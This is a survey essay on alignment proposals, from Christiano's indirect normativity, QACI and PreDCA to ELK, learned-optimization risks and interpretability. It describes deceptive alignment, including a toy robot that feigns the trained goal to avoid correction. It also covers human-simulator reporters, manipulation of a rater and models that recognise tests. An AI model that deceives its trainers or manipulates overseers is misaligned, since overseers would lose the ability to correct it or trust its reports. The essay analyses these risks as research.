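He later said the box had never really been necessary. He thought the more important idea was the third step, which he calls *explicit extrapolation*. This step defines Hugh's ideal wishes as whatever Hugh would arrive at in the favourable situation, so it needs no theory of how his present wishes relate to them.

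### Reasoning about a simulation without running it

Arthur only has to reason about what the simulated Hugh would conclude, as people reason about programs they have never run. It doesn't have to run the simulation, and probably couldn't. For example, Arthur can be fairly sure that no amount of thought would lead Hugh to want his family photographs destroyed for no reason. It would be much less sure what Hugh would conclude about the ethics of population growth, so until it knows more, it has a reason to avoid steps that would be disastrous under some of the likely answers.

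An AI about as clever as its designers should also be able to work out that the program in its goal resembles the living Hugh, whom it can watch and question for clues.

But the plan requires Arthur to be good at this kind of reasoning before it is powerful enough to do harm. *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* objects that designs like Christiano's seem to need superhuman power before they can solve their philosophical problems. If Arthur is better at acquiring computers than at guessing what Hugh would think, it might decide that it can't find the answer without running the simulation, and seize enormous resources to run it. If Arthur already expects the simulated Hugh to hate that plan, it will hold back.

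In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano answers that an AI that is uncertain about the outcome of reflection will behave sensibly given that uncertainty. This is plausible if its uncertainty is reasonable, but if Arthur is confidently wrong about the simulated Hugh, it will act on the mistake.

### Considered judgment as a fixed point

In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano describes a version in which the person, Hugh, has only a few days to answer each question *Q*. He can run experiments, write programs, consult friends, and put any other question to an oracle *J*, which answers at once. His final answer is written *R*(*Q*, *J*). The oracle gives Hugh's *considered judgment* if *J*(*Q*) = *R*(*Q*, *J*) for every question, so that a few more days with the same oracle wouldn't change any of its answers.

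Under this definition, a person's considered judgment can be far better than any judgment he could reach alone. To find out whether White can force a win from a chess position, Hugh lists White's legal moves and asks the oracle about the position each one leads to. The oracle's answers come from Hugh doing the same thing one move later. His considered judgment about chess could be perfect even though he only ever has to recognise checkmate and combine a few answers correctly.

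A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one oracle exists that further reflection would leave unchanged, if its answers may be random, but it doesn't guarantee that this oracle is good. Christiano imagines a text *V* that would lead Hugh to answer any question with *V* after reading it. An oracle that always replied with *V* would then satisfy the definition. He considers this extreme case unlikely, since Hugh can answer some questions without consulting the oracle, but he takes seriously the possibility that milder errors would spread from answer to answer. As a remedy, he proposes that Hugh check his own reasoning in extraordinary detail, or ask only questions whose chains of sub-questions end.

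Christiano also explains how to approximate the oracle with a powerful predictor. The machine asks the real Hugh for help with 1% of questions and predicts his answers to the other 99%. Its model of Hugh is therefore updated, unlike the one in the 2012 definition. If the training questions are random files, nearly all of them will be gibberish, so a predictor could be right about 99.999% of them and wrong about every question that makes sense. Christiano therefore has the predictor generate training questions like the ones Hugh actually puts to the oracle.

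### QACI: a question, an answer and the time between them

Tamsin Leake's *question-answer counterfactual interval*, or QACI, also uses questions and answers, but bases them on a real event. Hugh receives a file containing a question and, perhaps a week later, saves a file containing his answer. Arthur's goal refers to the answer Hugh would have saved if the question had been different. An imagined answer can lead to further questions, so a single week can stand in for a very long period of thought. Leake's index to the research, *the QACI alignment plan*, lists posts on using QACI to implement coherent extrapolated volition.

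The two files and the interval between them replace the brain recording. Arthur considers the whole world as it was that week, including Hugh's desk and friends, and changes only the file, so nobody needs to define the boundary between Hugh and his surroundings.

The difficulty is telling Arthur mathematically which part of the world is the file. Leake calls this the *blob location problem*. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* uses a function that splits a world into a piece of data and everything else, and provides a way to replace that data. When Arthur applies one of these splits to other possible worlds, it will nearly always get garbage. The hope is that the correct splits succeed often enough for their answers to outweigh the noise. Leake and Persson give a full mathematical version in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, but whether the signal outweighs the noise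 depends on what data the incorrect splits pick out.

QACI also has a psychological difficulty. If the real question was a random file, a Hugh who instead finds a meaningful question about ethics can tell that something odd is going on. Christiano raised the same problem about his own random training questions. He hoped that people would still behave sensibly, but thought their behaviour would be hard to predict and essentially impossible to test.

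### PreDCA: the agents that brought the AI about

In Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (*precursor detection, classification and assistance*), Arthur looks for the agents whose choices brought it into existence, works out which of them is its user, infers that user's utility function and helps to maximise it. PreDCA uses neither a recording nor a file.

An agent is a *precursor* if Arthur would not have existed without that agent's actual behaviour. Hugh qualifies if he switched Arthur on, but Hugh's grandmother may qualify too, so Arthur needs a further test, which is roughly to pick the nearest precursor.

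Arthur infers what Hugh wants by weighting possible utility functions. Each function *U* gets a weight proportional to 2^(−*K*(*U*)) / *p*(*U*), where *K*(*U*) is the length in bits of the shortest description of *U*, and *p*(*U*) is the chance that a policy picked at random would do at least as well by *U* as Hugh does. A function therefore gets more weight if it is simple and if a random policy would be unlikely to match Hugh's performance on it.

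For example, take two invented candidates. "Hugh wants to move files around" needs 10 bits, and 1 random policy in 2⁵ would do as well as he does, so its weight is 2⁻¹⁰ × 2⁵ = 2⁻⁵. "Hugh wants his photographs in date order" needs 30 bits, but only 1 random policy in 2⁵⁰ would match him, so its weight is 2²⁰. Arthur considers the second about 34 million times as likely. (Hugh's mistakes complicate this, since he often fails to do what would serve his goals.)

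In PreDCA, Arthur's goal is defined by the real Hugh's utility function, so Arthur treats its model of Hugh as evidence about that function. The goal refers to Hugh as he was before Arthur started, so neither manipulation nor a real change of mind can alter it later.

PreDCA depends on *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy's theory of how an agent can reason about a physical world that contains it, including which programs that world is running. Kosoy called the protocol the most promising direction she knew of for solving alignment, but reported that the strongest objection to the theory is an apparent conflict between its *monotonicity principle* and people's preferences. Roughly, the principle doesn't allow an agent to consider a world worse merely because an additional program is running in it, whereas most people would prefer that a program amounting to a mind in agony did not run. Every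 solution Kosoy knew of required accepting some strange philosophical conclusion.

### Whether the definition picks out Hugh

The 2012 definition selects the shortest program that fits the data, and that program might not be much like Hugh. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had already described how this could happen. If the laws of physics are simple, the shortest description of Hugh's behaviour may be a description of the whole universe plus directions for finding him in it. It's then unclear what it would mean to put that program in an imaginary room with a powerful computer.

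A more worrying possibility is that the shortest program simulates someone other than Hugh. Suppose a simple set of physical laws gives rise to a civilisation with huge computing resources, and its members learn that people elsewhere use the shortest matching program to make important decisions. They could arrange for some easily located part of their world to reproduce Hugh's recorded behaviour exactly, then output whatever suits them once the record ends. *Response to “What does the universal prior actually look like?”* discusses how such a civilisation might choose which predictions to corrupt, by estimating how much each one matters and how few resources it would take to corrupt. If the program that simulates this civilisation is even one bit shorter than the one that actually models Hugh, the definition selects it. Collecting more data about Hugh doesn't help if the civilisation can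 simulate him well enough to match all of it.

Christiano had a good reply to a different worry, that a slightly wrong simulation of a mind would be useless because minds are so fragile. He argued that this fragility makes a person easier to specify, because a slightly broken model soon makes predictions that don't match the data. But this only rules out models that fail by accident. The civilisation's program is designed to fail after the recording has ended, so the recorded data can't rule it out.

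If engineers had a working emulation of Hugh's brain, they could write that program into the definition and skip the search. This would remove the impostor, but the technology may arrive long after powerful AI. QACI and PreDCA don't avoid the problem. In QACI, Arthur has to find the right file among many possible worlds. In PreDCA, a false theory of the world, such as one in which Arthur is part of somebody's simulation, could lead Arthur to mistake the simulator for the user.

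### Whether Arthur can influence the answer

In one version of Christiano's proposal, the simulated Hugh outputs a single number, and Arthur tries to make it large. Arthur can affect the number even though the simulation is a program with no inputs, which gives the same result every time. The simulated Hugh has enough computing power to work out what Arthur's world is like and what Arthur does there, and he can base his number on that. If Arthur looks after the archive, the number is high. Arthur's choice affects the number without sending any signal, much as a person's choices affect what a perfect forecaster has already written about her.

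Readers of the proposal soon pointed out that if the simulated Hugh studies Arthur while still deciding what to value, Arthur might influence that decision. For instance, Arthur could be the kind of agent that cooperates only if Hugh chooses a goal that is trivially easy to achieve. Hugh would foresee this and might give in. One reader thought this was a strong argument against indirect normativity as a whole.

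The reply was that the simulated Hugh should keep Arthur out until the definition is finished. The program takes no input from outside, and the people inside it don't run or imitate Arthur while working out the definition. The finished definition can then refer to what Arthur does, so his actions still count. This rule seems sound, but the mathematics doesn't enforce it. The simulated Hugh has to think of it himself before he first uses his computer to look at the outside world.

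*An argument against indirect normativity* reports a further objection, which Christiano agreed was serious. It omits the details because they involved "basilisks", arguments in which a merely possible agent threatens people who think about it, and the forum had banned that subject. One reply was that the simulated researchers can notice any danger that people can notice today, and can refuse to bargain with anyone until they understand bargaining. Another was that this kind of blackmail threatens many AI designs, however they get their goals. If so, it is a reason to understand blackmail before building any such AI, and counts only slightly against this proposal in particular.

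### Whether Hugh would still be Hugh

Even with the right program and no interference, a thousand years of thought could change what Hugh cares about. Christiano concedes in *Indirect decision theory* that judging entire possible worlds might require us to think so long and hard that we became "very different people than we are today".

He suggests asking about actions instead. Let *U*(*w*) be how good Hugh would judge a world *w* after ideal reflection, and *U*′(*a*) how good he would judge an action *a*. An AI that maximises the expected value of *U*′(*a*) doesn't need Hugh to have a view on everything that could exist. After reflection, he only needs to be as wise as the AI, because the AI can't base its choice on benefits it can't foresee. This is close to approval-direction, which limits such drift by cutting the reflection to a few hours.

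Reflection could go wrong in ways other than drift. A commenter on *Deliberation as a method to find the actual preferences* lists some: people predictably do stupid things, they create helpers whose aims differ from their own, and they judge badly when they meet something unlike anything they have seen. A simulated Hugh with a thousand copies and an immense computer would have many opportunities for all three.

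Hugh may also not be clever enough to benefit from the time. Christiano expects that a four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would be no better than the child's first reaction. He argues that adults may have crossed a threshold, because they know to ask questions like "How should I approach this?" and a few days gives them time to use the answers. He thinks there is a good chance of this but is not certain. Even if he is wrong, he expects our considered judgment to be much wiser than we are.

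Another criticism is that people can already describe ways the procedure might fail, such as social pressure among the copies. If they would reject its result in those cases, the result can't be what they mean by their values. This seems right as a point about definitions, but it matters less to Christiano, who needed only a goal that isn't terrible. The simulated Hugh can also read about the same failures and take precautions.

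### Whether an idealised self has authority

Philosophers argued about idealised judges long before anyone proposed building one into an AI. Under Roderick Firth's 1952 *ideal-observer* theory, an act is right if it would win the approval of an observer who knew all the non-moral facts, could imagine them vividly, and was impartial, dispassionate and consistent. *Ideal-advisor* theories concern what is good for a particular person, as judged by an improved version of that person.

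Peter Railton defended a theory of this second kind in 1986. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so on this theory clear fluids are good for Lonnie. The theory relies on what Lonnie-Plus would want for the actual Lonnie rather than for himself, because someone with full knowledge has different needs.

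The theory explains how people can be wrong about their own good. It also keeps that good connected to them, because the advisor starts from Lonnie's own psychology. Railton thought something couldn't be good for a person if it wouldn't appeal to him at all even when he was rational and fully aware.

David Sobel argued in 1994 that a fully informed advisor may be impossible. To compare the lives open to someone, the advisor has to know what each is like from the inside, but what some lives are like depends on not knowing the others. A person raised in a closed religious community experiences it partly as someone who has never seen the alternatives, and an advisor who has lived many other lives can't experience it that way. If the advisor instead forgot each life before starting the next and remembered them all at the end, he would have memories formed from different points of view and no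 obvious way to rank them. Sobel also worried that such an advisor might see the ordinary person's life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and might wish that person dead.

Connie Rosati added in 1995 that a person's response to vivid information depends on her character, and that appreciating some lives takes traits that would prevent her from appreciating others. An advisor who could appreciate them all would have a very different personality, so Rosati asked why the actual person should care what this advisor wants. Even if the advisor developed from her, its reactions have authority only if she has some reason, from her current standpoint, to regard the changes as improvements.

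A defender can limit the idealisation to the information the choice requires. Lonnie needs only one medical fact to decide whether to drink milk, and learning it wouldn't turn him into someone else. This limit is harder to apply to the choice of a career or a religion, because the relevant information includes what it is like to live that way.

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) recommended ideal-preference theories as a promising basis for the ethics of a very powerful AI, so these objections apply there as well. Some of them are weaker against Christiano's definition. Railton was defining a person's good, so it is a serious problem for him if there is no single correct ranking of lives. Christiano can accept any of several rankings, as long as acting on it would be tolerable. Rosati's question is harder for him to set aside, because Hugh might approve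 of the procedure today and still be horrified by its conclusion.

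## Attaching a goal to the right part of a learned model

Engineers could in principle write Christiano's 2012 definition directly into an AI's code. They can't do that with a system that gets its goals from training, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the system so that it scores better on examples. Suppose training has given Arthur a good concept of what Hugh wants. Training must also make that concept Arthur's goal, but it could easily produce a similar goal instead that earns the same score.

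Suppose Hugh has correctly labelled 2,000 past clean-ups of his archive as good or bad. At least three goals fit every label, but they differ on a new clean-up that destroys some photographs Hugh would want to keep while leaving the archive looking fine.

| Possible goal | Fits the 2,000 labels? | The new clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Do the clean-ups that Hugh wants | Yes | Bad |
| Do the clean-ups that Hugh would label good after looking at the archive | Yes | Good, since Hugh won't notice the loss |
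| Bring about situations that Arthur's training records label good | Yes | Good if it gets into the records with the right label, which Arthur might arrange |

### The labelling process as a rival goal

Demski's bridge-building system could fool a fixed recogniser with a video because the recogniser's only input was camera images. *Stable Pointers to Value II* therefore considers applying a *classifier*, a program that sorts cases into categories, to the system's world-model instead.

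This is an improvement because the classifier should reject a plan to play a video in front of the camera, even if nobody anticipated that trick. When the system considers the plan, its world-model represents a screen and no bridge. The design can also cope with changes in the system's picture of physics. If the system switches from modelling solid beams to modelling atoms, it can relearn the classifier from the original examples.

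But a good world-model also includes the labellers and their files, so the classifier could still learn "whatever people labelled as bridge-building for this system". Suppose there are 10,000 examples and the labellers got 20 of them wrong, perhaps by mistaking piers for bridges. The intended concept matches 9,980 labels, while the concept of what people labelled matches all 10,000. If the labellers had made no mistakes, both concepts would match every label.

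A reader of Demski's post compared this to a system that always practises the piano in a green room and concludes that playing the piano means playing it in a green room. Engineers can correct that error by training the system in other rooms. But however many rooms they use, each one was chosen for training, so the system could still conclude that playing the piano means playing it in a room chosen for training.

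The learning algorithm could still select the intended concept. Learning algorithms favour some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. They often favour simpler ones, and "bridge" may be simpler to represent than a set of records about bridges. The designers would then be relying on this bias, and they couldn't use the labels to confirm that it favoured the intended concept.

As a fix, Demski proposes that people judge the hypotheses as well as the examples. The system would learn to predict these judgments and use them to choose among hypotheses. Demski isn't sure how this should work, but in one version people classify made-up cases, such as a robot building a sturdy bridge in a world with no people to label it. Most people would call that bridge-building, but under the rival hypothesis it isn't, because that world contains no labels.

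The drawback is that the system has to explain its hypotheses in terms people understand. Its world-model may be nothing like theirs, and Demski calls explaining it a Pandora's box of its own.

Made-up cases also fail to rule out a closely related hypothesis, that the goal is "whatever the people training this system would call bridge-building if someone described it to them". This hypothesis fits the robot's bridge because it is defined by people's judgments, including the one they made about that bridge. An AI with this goal could satisfy it with a misleading description as well as by building a bridge. People could reject the hypothesis directly only if the system explained it clearly enough for them to see how it differs from the one they want.

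### Predicting Hugh's answer instead of reporting the truth

An AI that answers questions can go wrong in the same way. Its designers want it to report what it knows, but predicting what a person would say gets the same score whenever the person is right. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting honest reports about things people can't observe.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes recent camera footage and a possible plan, and forecasts what the camera will show. The AI carries out plans whose forecast footage looks good to people. Some of these plans might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't forecast the footage correctly. So the designers add a *reporter*,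 which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

Training might produce either of two reporters:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag".
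- The *human simulator* takes only the footage and the plan, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer.

Both answer every training question correctly, so they get the same score. If the people who wrote the training answers made mistakes, the simulator scores higher because it copies the mistakes.

Suppose Hugh asks whether his photographs from 1987 are safe. Arthur's world-model represents them as lost on a failed disk, but their thumbnails still appear on the screen. A direct translator answers no, while a human simulator answers yes because Hugh would conclude that from the screen. If Arthur uses the human simulator's answers to choose plans, it has a reason to keep the thumbnails but none to protect the photographs.

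An AI that contains an overseer-model is especially likely to have this problem. In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano gives two reasons why training might favour predicting the person. The training answers may contain predictable errors, and an AI that already predicts people for other purposes can reuse that ability, but may have to learn from scratch how to put its own knowledge into words. Arthur's overseer-model is already most of a human simulator. Even so, Christiano reports that a large fraction of the optimists he has talked to in machine learning expect to find a way to get smart enough models to report their beliefs honestly.

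Perfect feedback doesn't guarantee that the goal attaches to the right part of the model. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give the example of an AI that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Every label is right, but the AI is later given code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. An AI that predicts correctness and an AI that predicts the engineer's verdict would both have scored perfectly in training, but they would disagree about this code.

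Their main theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method does not distinguish between agents that perform equally well, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. They also prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a pattern the AI can learn, every fully capable agent simulates the evaluator, because doing so earns the highest score.

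The paper's title is stronger than its main theorem, which shows that methods that depend only on behaviour cannot be guaranteed to succeed. The theorem does not establish how often such methods would produce a simulator. It also does not rule out methods that examine the AI's internal workings, or that favour honest answers for some reason other than their score.

Researchers have proposed several ways to break the tie. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one that uses pairs of worlds with identical footage. For example, the diamond might be safe in one world, while in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. A human simulator gives the same answers in both, so the designers reward reporters whose answers differ. This penalises the simulator, but a reporter can also earn the reward with false answers that vary with the hidden facts.

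Honest answering may be more complicated than predicting human answers, and therefore harder for training to find. Christiano's proposal in *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* tries to offset the extra complexity by using the honest answers to help model the human. Roughly, if the predicted human answers have to agree with the honest ones on the training questions, the honest answers narrow down what the human can be like, so the AI needs less additional information to model the human. Christiano later wrote that he didn't think the algorithm succeeded, though he was reasonably optimistic that some approach would.

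*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality and tells the model the quality of each. In use, the model has to act as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. The hope is that it can extrapolate from better and worse evaluators to an ideal one. But no real evaluator is ideal, so the model might instead extrapolate to one that shares the blind spots of all the evaluators it was trained under.

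### A copied goal and a goal that points

The same ambiguity affects what Arthur pursues. Suppose training turns Arthur into a planner with its own goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways such a system can take in the *training objective*, the measure that training uses to score it. In *internalisation*, training adjusts the system's own goal until it matches the objective. In *modelling*, the system learns about the objective as a fact about the world, and its own goal may still differ from it.

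*Risks from Learned Optimization* predicts that a system with enough varied training will fully represent the training objective in one of three ways. It may have an internalised copy of the objective as its goal. It may have a goal that points at its own model of the objective, which the paper calls corrigible alignment. Or it may be *deceptively aligned*, meaning that it has a different goal and serves the objective only so that training won't change that goal.

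Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* borrows an analogy from Buck Shlegeris in which God wants people to follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he already has God's values. Martin Luther follows it because he has resolved to do what it says, and he studies it to find out what that is. *does sgd produce deceptive alignment* represents the deceptive system with Blaise Pascal, who argued that believing in God is the safer bet.

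If Arthur has an internalised goal, it simply wants duplicates gone, captions kept and albums in date order. Like the assistant that just wants apples, it has no reason to change these aims if it learns that Hugh prefers something else. If its goal instead points at what Hugh wants, its aims change whenever its model of Hugh's wishes does.

The main argument that pointing is easier to learn is that a pointer has a shorter description than an internalised goal. Suppose a full description of Hugh's wishes takes 50,000 bits. An internalised goal has to contain all of them. A pointer might take a few hundred bits, because Arthur's world-model already covers much of what Hugh wants and Arthur can look up the rest in Hugh's letters as needed. If training tends to find systems with short descriptions, it should tend to find pointers.

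Hubinger and colleagues also give arguments against this. Looking things up takes time, so if training favours fast systems, it favours internalised goals. They don't know how large this effect is. Arthur must also have a model of the training objective before a pointer to that model can improve his score, and by then he may have become deceptive.

One example of deception involves a robot in a small grid. Training rewards the robot for reaching corner A, but the robot wants to reach corner B as often as possible over five rounds. Its designers correct it only during the first two rounds. If it goes to B in the first round, they change its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two rounds, it keeps its goal and can reach B in the other three. The robot will deceive its designers in this way only if its goal extends beyond the current round, it knows what training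 selects for, and it expects the corrections to stop.

A deceptive system saves as much description length as one with a pointer, since it can also look up the training objective instead of storing it. The argument from description length therefore favours both over a system with an internalised goal, and doesn't show that Arthur would want what Hugh wants.

Their behaviour in training doesn't settle it either, because all three kinds of system behave the same way. Hubinger compares this to training a classifier on blue examples of one shape and red examples of another, then swapping the colours. The classifier could go by colour or shape, and in practice goes by colour. The outcome depends on what is easiest for the learning algorithm, which Hubinger says researchers don't understand well.

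### How exact the pointer must be

Later in 2019, Hubinger became more worried about pointing itself. In *Towards a mechanistic understanding of corrigibility* (evhub, 2019), he called it "a pretty unstable operation" because a pointer that is even slightly off leads to a different objective. In *More variations on pseudo-alignment*, he named the result *corrigible pseudo-alignment*, in which the pointer leads to a stand-in that matches the objective only in familiar conditions.

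Arthur's world-model contains many such stand-ins. Hugh's wishes affect his opinion of a clean-up, his opinion affects the rating he types, and a file stores the rating. A pointer could point to any of these, and in an honest training process they nearly always agree. An error in a copied goal may affect only one part of it, such as the order of the albums, but a misdirected pointer replaces the whole goal. As Arthur learns more, it only gets better at pursuing the replacement.

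An exact pointer to the training objective isn't enough either. Hubinger and colleagues note that a system with such a pointer is corrigible with respect to that objective, but not necessarily with respect to its programmers' intentions. If the objective is a high rating from Hugh, a perfect pointer to it gives Arthur a reason to manipulate Hugh.

Hubinger suggests pointing only at a person's short-term preferences, which include preferences about how the AI should change. If Arthur's first pointer is roughly right, Arthur will recognise that Hugh wants it to improve the pointer, much as Christiano expects an AI with a vague understanding of Hugh to ask him what to do. This requires an agent that corrects its own starting assumptions about Hugh. Hubinger thinks such agents are fairly natural, because anyone who trusts another person's beliefs on a subject more than their own would want to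 adopt those beliefs.

Wei Dai, another alignment researcher, replied that nobody had defined short-term preferences, and he doubted that serving them would be safe. Hugh may want to stay in control yet not realise he has lost it, for instance after an argument from his AI has changed his mind. This objection seems right to me insofar as it implies that a rough pointer is self-correcting only if Hugh would notice its errors.

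A reader of Hubinger's second post questioned whether the distinction between copying and pointing is clear. The reader imagined a model stored as ten billion bits that would pursue a very different goal, just as capably, if a particular hundred of those bits were flipped. Such a model seems to have a short pointer, but the reader asked whether internalisation could also have produced it. Until someone can say which internal structures count as pointers, engineers can't check whether a system has one.

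### Finding the concept and making it the goal

Engineers could look inside Arthur for the right concept and make it the goal themselves, instead of waiting to see which goal training produces. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*, Byrnes describes how this might work in an AI that learns somewhat like a brain.

He starts with a person whose greatest hero says that the moon is awesome. In his account, one part of the brain produces thoughts and another gives each thought a *valence*, a value that makes it attractive or unattractive. After that, thoughts involving the moon get a high valence. The person starts gazing at the moon, might collect moon-themed trading cards, and would oppose a villain who planned to blow it up.

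The plan does the same to an AI on purpose:

1. The AI learns about the world, including human language, until it has a concept of human flourishing.
2. Engineers find the pattern of activity inside the AI that corresponds to this concept.
3. They set the value of that pattern very high, and perhaps set the value of everything else to zero.

The AI then favours plans that strongly activate the concept. It shouldn't want to trick itself into believing that people are flourishing, because it judges that plan by its present values, and the plan wouldn't make people flourish.

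When engineers look for the concept in the model, they may again find a closely related one instead. For example, they might look for the activity that occurs when someone in a video says "human flourishing", but that activity could represent a person saying those words rather than flourishing itself. Byrnes would check a candidate by studying when it is active and what it connects to. Engineers also have to act after the AI has the concept and before it can resist them. As the AI learns more, the ideas that make up the concept may no longer go together. Byrnes says the plan gives no control over which of them the AI would then care about.

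He prefers human flourishing to coherent extrapolated volition as a target because people can recognise examples of flourishing, whereas he has no idea what a world that satisfied extrapolated volition would look like. He also avoids "I am being helpful", because engineers would have to catch the AI being sincerely helpful to find the corresponding activity, and a scheming AI could behave the same way. The same objection partly applies to "what Hugh wants". Engineers could look for Arthur's concept of Hugh's wishes while it watches Hugh, but they couldn't easily identify "I am doing what Hugh wants". They would have to hope that placing a high value on the concept leads Arthur to fulfil Hugh's wishes rather than do something more like collecting trading cards.

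Byrnes says he doesn't know whether the plan would lead to a good future, and calls it the least bad plan he has.

John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* makes a similar proposal, which he calls "Just Retarget the Search". It assumes that the AI develops an internal concept of a suitable target, such as what the user intends, and a general-purpose search process that can work towards many different goals. Engineers would find both and connect the search to the concept. Wentworth expects that in practice they will need to write the target in the AI's internal language and repeat the operation during training. He guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express this way than "human values".

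If this worked, engineers could set the goal directly and wouldn't have to worry about which one training produced. But they would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be fatal. Hubinger's worry about exactness therefore applies here too.

Both of Wentworth's assumptions could fail. An AI might have no single search process to redirect. If most of its skill lies in thinking of good plans, and it has learned to think of plans that suit its old goal, changing how it scores plans may not change its behaviour enough. *The pointer resolution problem* argues that even if the AI has a counterpart to the intended concept, that counterpart could be very fuzzy. A fuzzy concept of what Hugh wants might cover ordinary clean-ups well but not settle what he wants in unusual ones.

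### What interpretability can find so far

Both plans depend on *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside AI systems. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites earlier work in which signals inside language models predicted whether a statement was true, even when the models' text was misleading. This suggests that models often represent information that their text leaves out, and an honest reporter would need that information.

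In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. They recovered it both with methods that used only the model's outputs and with methods that examined its internal activity. One internal method, the *logit lens*, shows which words the model would produce if it stopped partway through its calculation. The experiment shows that researchers can find a simple hidden fact inside a model, but because the output-only methods also worked, it doesn't show that they can find facts that questioning would miss. Cywiński and colleagues call it a proof of concept and want to test the methods on more complex models.

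*MechELK* (2026) proposes a more general framework and sets out tests on three openly available language models. One test uses models trained to answer factual questions wrongly while retaining knowledge of the right answers. The measure of success is how often the extracted answer is true.

Behavioural tests alone can mislead. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how Anthropic's tests found no misalignment in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was much better than earlier models at recognising when it was being tested. This is a good reason to look inside models, but retargeting a model requires much more than detecting that it knows it is being tested. Engineers would have to find a precise concept, find whatever chooses the model's actions, and connect the two without breaking either.

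In the experiments on hidden knowledge, the researchers could also tell when a method had succeeded, because they had chosen the secret word or used questions with known answers. Engineers working on Arthur would have no such answers for what Hugh wants. They could stage a case in which the closely related concepts give different answers, for example by removing photographs from a copy of the archive without telling Hugh. If the activity they have found stays the same while Hugh remains content, it probably represents his opinion and not his wishes. If it changes when the photographs are removed, that is better evidence that it represents his wishes, but it could instead represent what the engineers would say, since they know the photographs are missing.

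## How the modelled person differs from the real one

If engineers manage to connect Arthur's goal to its overseer-model, Arthur serves Hugh only as well as the model matches him. The model can differ from Hugh because his choices fit more than one account of what he wants, he thinks in concepts that Arthur may not share, an accurate model copies his mistakes, and he changes from one day to the next. More data about Hugh, such as clicks, ratings and conversations, could reduce some of these differences, but others would remain however much data Arthur had.

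### Opposite wishes behind the same choices

Arthur watches Hugh sort through pairs of duplicate photographs. One copy in each pair has a caption, and Hugh always keeps that one. At least three different people would do this:

| | What he wants | How he chooses | What he keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rational Hugh** | *R*: +1 for keeping the captioned copy, −1 for keeping the plain one | Takes the option with the highest score | The captioned copy |
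| **Perverse Hugh** | −*R*: −1 for keeping the captioned copy, +1 for keeping the plain one | Takes the option with the lowest score | The captioned copy |
| **Rule-following Hugh** | Nothing: 0 for either | Follows the rule "keep captions" | The captioned copy |

Arthur could watch a million pairs without learning which Hugh it is dealing with, but it needs to know this to help him. If Hugh is rational, Arthur should protect the captioned copies. If Hugh is perverse, Arthur should delete them, because he has been trying to get rid of them and failing. If Hugh is the rule-following version, he doesn't care what Arthur does.

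Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. They divide a person into a reward function *R*, which represents what he wants, and a *planner* *p*, which turns his wants into behaviour and includes all his biases. His behaviour is *p*(*R*). Let −*p* be the planner that treats any reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), so someone with the opposite wants and the opposite planner would behave identically. More generally, any reward function fits any behaviour when combined with a suitable planner. The proof assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

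Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't single out the real person. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that describes both. The program for the perverse double is only slightly longer than the one for the real person, because it just needs two added minus signs. The rule-follower is about as simple as any candidate can be, since his description contains only the behaviour that every candidate has to reproduce.

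Another very simple candidate is a person who, at every moment, wants to do exactly what he does. In a talk about the result, Armstrong remarks that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to treat every decision we make as the best we could have made. If Hugh deletes an album by clicking the wrong button, then under this model he wanted the album gone.

The correct description is probably longer, because it has to record which of Hugh's actions are mistakes and how large they are. For example, psychologists found that when people thought about the last digits of their social security numbers, it changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner has to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann call this part of their argument a conjecture and support it with examples. They also assume a reasonable programming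 language, since someone could invent one in which the correct description is a single symbol. But the near-tie between Hugh and his perverse double doesn't depend on the conjecture.

### Supplying the missing assumptions

People constantly work out what others want, and they often agree. When Hugh swears after clicking a button, his sister knows he didn't mean to click it. The theorem applies to her as much as to Arthur, so she must be relying on something besides Hugh's behaviour and a preference for simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann call this extra knowledge *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

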